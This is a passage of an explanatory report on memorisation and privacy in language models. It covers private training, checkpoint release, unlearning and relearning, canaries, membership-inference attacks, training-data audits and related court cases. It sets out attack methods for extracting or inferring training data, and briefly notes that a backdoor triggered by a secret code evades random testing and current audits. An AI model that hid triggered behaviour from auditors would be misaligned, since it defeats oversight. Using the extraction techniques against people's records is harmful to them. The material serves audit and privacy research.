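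Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Wikipedia articles written after its pretraining data ended, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automatic checker found support for 37.7% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% with $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 8$ had taught it no measurable new facts about these topics. When the private models had not learned a rare fact, they often wrote a false claim instead of leaving the fact out.

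Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. An attacker may still be able to extract telephone numbers that the model memorised during ordinary pretraining.

### Which checkpoints the developer releases

The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step, so a developer can publish every checkpoint without weakening the resulting privacy guarantee. But most attackers see only the final model, a situation that *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) calls the hidden-state setting.

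VaultGemma's figures show why keeping the intermediate weights secret might help. The noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.61, and one sequence can contribute at most 1. Someone with the weights from every step could look for that contribution in each update separately, although they would not know which steps used the sequence. If they had only the final weights, they would see all the updates combined. If the contributions simply added up, the noise over 100,000 steps would have a standard deviation of about 194, while a sequence used in four batches would contribute at most 4.

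Steinke and colleagues turned this simplified picture into an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for the final model alone. They compared it with the standard analysis, and with the privacy loss that they could demonstrate by attacking a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2:

| Batch size | $\varepsilon$ if every step is visible | Estimated $\varepsilon$ for the final model | $\varepsilon$ demonstrated by attack |
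|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The attack gives a lower limit on what the model reveals, since a better attack might reveal more. The estimate is not a guaranteed upper limit, because Steinke and colleagues constructed artificial cases that exceed it, including one in which the final weights store all the earlier steps. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which the final model reveals as much as the full set of checkpoints. Keeping checkpoints secret therefore probably helps in ordinary training, but no theorem shows that it always does.

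Some methods guarantee more privacy when the attacker sees only the final model. *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (2024) presents one but states that its guarantee does not cover systems that log intermediate checkpoints. A leaked backup of a checkpoint could therefore invalidate the guarantee.

Without differential privacy, old checkpoints are a more direct risk. An attacker may be able to extract a record from an earlier checkpoint even if the final model has forgotten it, and can learn more from several checkpoints than from one. Even a checkpoint that has not yet memorised a record can help an attacker. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) tests whether an item was in the training data by comparing the final model's score for it with scores for similar items. The test found the most training items when those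 comparison scores came from a checkpoint early in training, before memorisation had set in. A developer who wants to benefit from forgetting should therefore keep earlier checkpoints private or delete them.

### After training: unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Exact unlearning means retraining without them, which is expensive for a large model. It also fails to protect the records if someone has kept the old model, as Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed. Their attack compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token:

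$$\log q = \log p_{\text{after}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}})$$

$p_{\text{before}}$ is the old model's probability for a token, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the retrained model's. When $w$ is greater than 1, the score $q$ favours tokens that became less likely after the deletion. Suppose the old model gives the right token a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.40, so greedy decoding picks the wrong one. If the retrained model gives them 0.05 and 0.45, then with $w = 2$ the right token scores about five times as high as the wrong one.

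Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, then retrained it after deleting a tenth of the data. Given the first half of each deleted passage, the old model alone reproduced the rest for 10.1% of passages, the retrained model alone for 0.4%, and the two models together for 22.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using both models instead of the old one alone raised the rate less, from 38.4% to 43.8%. Deleting a record can therefore help an attacker who has the old model find out what the developer deleted.

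Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the records to be removed. This often damages the model's other abilities, so many methods also train it on data that it should keep.

#### Starting from a grokked model

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, tested whether unlearning works better from a checkpoint saved after grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They took the best checkpoint from before grokking and one saved after it, typically around step 500,000, and tried to make each unlearn 15% or 50% of the training images in two classes.

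These are the accuracies for a larger classifier, a ResNet, when SCRUB removed 15% of the images. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the data to be kept and to produce different outputs on the data to be removed.

| Checkpoint | Images to be removed | Other training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 86.3% | 79.3% | 73.7% |
| The same, after unlearning | 85.4% | 78.5% | 73.1% |
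| After grokking | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |
| The same, after unlearning | 79.5% | 89.7% | 81.9% |

A model that had never trained on the removed images should classify them about as well as test images. After unlearning, the grokked model came close to this, whereas the earlier one barely changed. A membership test on the removed images, where 0.5 is ideal, scored 0.614 for the grokked model and 0.682 for the earlier one, so some trace of the images remained in both.

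Liang and Li explain the difference by comparing gradients. Before grokking, the gradients for the images to be removed and the images to be kept pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. A change that worsened the network's performance on one group therefore worsened it on the other. After grokking, the similarity was 0.426.

They also report that unlearning took 5 to 8 steps from the grokked checkpoint and 15 to 20 from the earlier one. This result comes from a smaller network and a different method, and both versions of that network ended with less than half their original test accuracy. When the researchers removed 50% of the images, the difference in speed almost disappeared.

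The evidence for language models is less direct. When Liang and Li fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on invented author profiles, the model as a whole did not grok, so they compared the profiles it had learned by epoch 20 of 100 with those it learned later. After gradient ascent on 50 examples, a measure of how easily the text could be extracted fell from 0.597 to 0.344 for the early group and to 0.518 for the late group. The early profiles may have been easier both to learn and to remove, so this result does not show that a later checkpoint is better.

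Reaching the grokked state took five to six times as much training, and Liang and Li present it mainly as a way to study what makes unlearning work. Training to that state may also increase the privacy risk to people whose data is not being unlearned. Membership inference is generally easier when a model is much more accurate on its training data than on test data. This gap was 19 percentage points for the grokked ResNet, compared with 6 points for the earlier checkpoint.

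#### Do removed data return?

Further training often restores what unlearning appeared to remove. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), researchers used three methods to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from a 7-billion-parameter model. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the model had regained nearly all of its performance on the biology test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain the removed items can also restore them, and points to similar sentence structure as the main cause.

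According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), most unlearning methods mainly change the strongest directions in a model's activations, and further training easily reverses these changes. Changes to weaker directions last longer. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that further training may also easily reverse the effects of curvature editing.

Some newer methods make removed data harder to recover by retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts about five topics from a model and then retrained it on two of them. The model could answer only 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) removed a tenth of a dataset and then fine-tuned the model on a tenth of what it had removed. With the best method, the removed text was still almost as hard to extract as from a model that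 had never trained on it.

That comparison with a model that never saw the data matters because fine-tuning can teach a model the answers as well as restore ones it had already learned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also found that recovery tends to need fewer examples when their format matches that of the data used for unlearning. An attempt to restore a record may therefore fail only because the tester chose the wrong format.

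A developer who keeps control of the weights can repeat the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* shows that this can take little compute, because the developer can save the original change to the weights and apply it again. Once the weights are public, however, anyone can fine-tune them without repeating the unlearning.

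## Auditing a model for what it has memorised and what it computes

An auditor checks claims about a model on behalf of someone else, such as a regulator, a court or a hospital whose records went into the training data. What the auditor can establish depends largely on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model can output a certain passage, or gets certain inputs right or wrong | Whether other prompts would reveal more, and how the model reaches its answers |
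| Final weights | The probability of any chosen passage, and whether a proposed algorithm survives interventions | Whether text that left no measurable trace was in the training data |
| Checkpoints, training data and code | When a passage became extractable, and whether the developer's account of training fits the weights | Whether the account leaves out a small amount of data |

### Canaries and exposure

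An auditor who gets involved before training starts can plant canaries, artificial records whose only purpose is to show how much the model memorises. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues used canaries such as "The random number is 281265017", with the nine digits chosen at random. After training, they ranked all the numbers that could have filled the gap, from the most to the least probable under the model, and computed the canary's exposure:

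$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possibilities. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 30, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits. One ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1.

The number 281265017 ranked first out of a billion candidates, but greedy decoding from "The random number is" would have missed it because the model's most probable first digit was 0. A search that followed the most promising digits at each step could find a fully memorised canary in about 100,000 queries.

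A canary can have an exposure above zero without being memorised. If the model never trained on a canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of an exposure of at least $b$ bits is $2^{-b}$. About one in eight such canaries would reach 3 bits by chance, but only about one in a billion would reach 30. An auditor who wants to detect weak memorisation therefore needs many canaries.

Ranking a billion numbers is slow, so the researchers usually scored a random sample and fitted a curve to estimate the rank. These estimates can go above 30 when the canary is far more probable than any alternative. Extraction always worked when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

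#### Exposure during training

The researchers also tracked exposure while training a small model on financial news, where the model saw one canary near the start of each pass through the data. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the canary, then fluctuated and tended to fall until the next pass. Exposure was 3 after one pass and 8 after three.

In a longer run on less data, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on unseen text was also lowest. Exposure had fallen slightly by the fortieth pass, although the canary still ranked first. Developers often stop training when the loss on unseen text is lowest, which in this run would have given them the checkpoint with the highest exposure.

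This model had only about 600,000 parameters and was trained on the canary many times. The researchers found much less memorisation in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which is too low for the canary to be extracted.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. The researchers trained two models on Wikipedia text to nearly the same accuracy and found very different exposures. One had memorised a canary, which appeared nine times in the training data, well enough for it to be extracted.

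Canaries have two limitations as an audit tool. An auditor cannot add them to a finished model, and a string of random digits may not behave like a real medical note, which contains standard phrases and may have near-copies elsewhere in the data.

### Membership inference with reference models

An auditor needs a membership test to find out whether a model trained on a real record. The simplest one classifies records with a low loss as training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this test on an image classifier that had trained on half of a set of 50,000 photographs. It was right for 60% of the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The test should have been most reliable for the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, but it was right for only 48% of them, because easy photographs have a low loss whether or not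 the model trained on them.

Their own test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), asks what loss to expect for each particular photograph. The auditor trains many reference models on similar data, some with the photograph $x$ and some without it, and records the loss on $x$ in each group. The score compares how well the two groups explain the loss $\ell$ of the model under audit:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$$

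Suppose the loss on an unusual photograph averages 1.5 in reference models trained on it and 3.5 in those that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both groups. If the audited model has a loss of 1.7, the score is about 85, which is strong evidence that the model was trained on the photograph. For an easy photograph with a loss of about 0.1 in both groups, the score is close to 1, and the test cannot show whether the photograph was in the training data. LiRA found ten times as many training photographs as earlier methods at very low false-positive rates.

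"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends judging a membership test by the share of members it finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. The rate needs to be this low because false positives can easily outnumber correct identifications when members are rare. If a test found 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and half the candidates were members, about 97% of the candidates it flagged would be members. If only one candidate in 1,000 were a member, that share would fall below 4%.

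#### Why language models are harder to test

The main obstacle to using LiRA is its need for reference models. Preen and Smith (2026) note in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* that it typically needs dozens, trained under the same conditions as the model being audited. Few auditors could afford to repeat a large language model's pretraining even once, so they usually rely on weaker tests that use the model's own loss or compare it with another available model.

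A single passage also leaves little trace, because a language model may see it only once among trillions of tokens. Even in the larger Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, loss barely distinguished book passages inserted once from those left out, although it distinguished passages inserted 64 times almost perfectly.

Membership inference on language models works well for heavily repeated text and poorly for most text that appears once. Fine-tuning data can be easier to detect, since the dataset is smaller and the model may train on it several times. Text used late in training is also easier to detect than text used early.

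A few passages can be easy to identify even if the average score doesn't show it. An auditor can use the conformal test described earlier to show that some passages were in the training data. But at a strict false-positive rate, the test detected only a few per cent of OLMo 2's Wikipedia passages, so a negative result is weak evidence that a passage was not in the training data.

### Predicting leakage from the weights alone

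Hospitals and statistics offices often let researchers train models on confidential records inside a secure facility. Before a model leaves, staff need to know whether it would disclose those records, but running LiRA on every model takes a lot of computation. Preen and Smith tested whether a quick calculation on the weights could identify the risky models without using any data.

One of their measures is the stable rank of a weight matrix $W$:

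$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\max_i s_i^2}$$

The singular values $s_i$ of $W$ measure how strongly $W$ stretches its input in different directions. A matrix with singular values of 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.5, while one that stretches all three directions equally has a stable rank of 3.

The researchers trained 44 simple networks on small photographs and 44 more on a table of numerical data, varying the size, learning rate and weight decay. They attacked each network with LiRA, using 64 reference models, and compared the results with the measures taken from the weights. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

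| Measure | Overall attack success: photographs | Overall attack success: table | Success at 0.1% false positives: photographs | Success at 0.1% false positives: table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

The log α-norm combines the size of the largest singular values with how quickly the rest decrease. It was the most consistent predictor of how well attacks with few false positives succeeded, but a weak one. Together with the accuracy gap, it explained only 16% to 19% of the variation in their success.

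Stable rank probably reflects network size more than memorisation, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank. Preen and Smith did not test their formulas on held-out networks or on transformers. They also measured every network after 100 passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the spectrum would show memorisation rising and falling between checkpoints. Staff might use these measures to decide which models to attack first, but not to certify a model as safe to release.

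### Checking a developer's account of training

To show that a record was never in the training data, an auditor has to know that the developer has disclosed the real data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), propose that the developer hand over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. The auditor could check the transcript by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much compute as the original.

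Their cheaper method uses the fact that a checkpoint remembers recent data best. For a passage $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, they measure

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the transcript is honest, $M$ should on average be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$, and then decline. This pattern appeared in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The peak was only a few hundredths in the loss, so the test needs averages over many passages. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, which makes that stage harder to check than the rest of the run.

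#### What the test can catch

The researchers simulated several kinds of false transcript. In one, the developer claims to have trained on data that it partly skipped, perhaps to exaggerate how much safety training a model received. To detect this, the auditor measures how much $M$ rose between two checkpoints for each claimed passage, and finds the increase that 10% of held-out passages fall below. If the developer skipped all the claimed data, about 10% of the claimed passages should fall below that threshold too. If 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the claimed data. With samples of only 1% of the data, this method could distinguish honest training from a run that skipped 5%.

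Another false transcript joined the start of one training run to the end of another, which would let a developer conceal what the second run had trained on earlier. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the data from before the join. Fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones also failed, because they lacked the expected memory of recent data.

Together, these checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The auditor can then rerun any suspicious stretch of training. The method also requires the developer to derive the starting weights and the data order from a digital fingerprint of the dataset, which makes it very hard to afterwards construct a false dataset that leads to the same model.

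#### How a developer could still deceive the auditor

Undisclosed data is the hardest problem, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of passages they don't have. Adding 50% more web text to one stretch of training, or 5% more data as computer code, moved the weights noticeably further than expected, but a smaller addition might not. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Small direct changes to the weights or false reports of the training settings might also escape notice.

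The method can therefore support a claim about most of the training data, but not a claim that one person's telephone number was absent. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist until the model generates them. The auditor also has to see confidential data and weights. The researchers present the method as a first proposal and do not prove that it resists every attack.

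### Auditing what a model computes

Testing a model's answers can also miss failures. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate on inputs of that kind could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular nine-digit code, testing 10,000 random codes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the right one.

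Knowing the algorithm would let an auditor reason about inputs that nobody has tried. For instance, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted for nested brackets predicts what the network will do with a string of any length. But they compared the program with the network only on strings of up to 150 tokens, so a claim about strings of 1,000 tokens would be an extrapolation. To guarantee such a claim, an auditor would need a limit on how much the program and the network can differ on any input, and BlockCert's limit is far too loose for real language models.

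Auditors can currently recover a whole algorithm only from small networks that perform one task. These include the modular addition networks, most of the small transformers in Huang and colleagues' study that generalised to longer inputs, and networks that researchers designed to be readable. For large language models, researchers can describe parts of the computation on particular kinds of prompt. These partial descriptions may support a narrow claim about, for example, how a model chooses between two names, but not the claim that the model has no hidden behaviour.

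An audit of the weights can also reveal an ability that queries miss. For example, it can find the addition network's method of adding when the network is late in circuit formation. The finding applies only to the checkpoint that the auditor examined.

### Legal tests that depend on extraction

#### Personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, considered when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Assessors must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

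The Board set no numerical threshold and left national authorities to decide case by case. The test applies to the model in the form and setting in which a company uses or releases it, so the same weights might pass behind a filtered service but fail once anyone can download them. The model would need a new assessment after further fine-tuning, which can make other people's data easier to extract.

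#### Copyright in Germany

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights organisation sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the law firm CMS, it claimed that ChatGPT's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both "the memorisation in the language models" and the chatbot's reproduction of the lyrics infringed copyright, as reported in AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). The evidence came from the finished, fine-tuned chatbot, but the ruling also covers what the weights contain.

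According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court considered that an exception for text and data mining clearly did not apply. OpenAI appealed. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, Preiss and Hersey (2025) expected the dispute to centre on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

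The same regional court applied similar reasoning to music in 2026, when GEMA won a case against the song generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated the model as containing copies because the songs could be extracted from it. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an approximate version of the original.

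#### Copyright in Britain

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge found that the model weights "do not store an infringing copy" and were purely the product of learned patterns (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

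This claim concerns the finished weights that people can download. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights behind the web version stay on servers outside the UK, so Stability might avoid liability for that version even if Getty won.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty's main argument, according to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, is that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If the court agrees, a model might infringe even if nobody could extract any training images from it.

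#### How easy does extraction have to be?

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of works it has memorised. If it is, copying the weights to another computer would also copy those works, even if the model never outputs them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. Lemley previously represented AI companies in some of the related lawsuits.

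The outcome of a court case could depend on which test the court uses. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised over two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only about an eighth of the book could practically be extracted. The first figure is relevant if the court asks what the weights contain, and the second if it asks what people can realistically get out. Neither would justify a general finding about whether language models store books, because the share varies so much from one book to another.

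None of these cases concerned an intermediate checkpoint. A developer who released such a checkpoint would be distributing a separate set of weights, which might contain a work that the final model can no longer reproduce. The developer therefore could not rely on an audit of the final model to answer a claim about the checkpoint.
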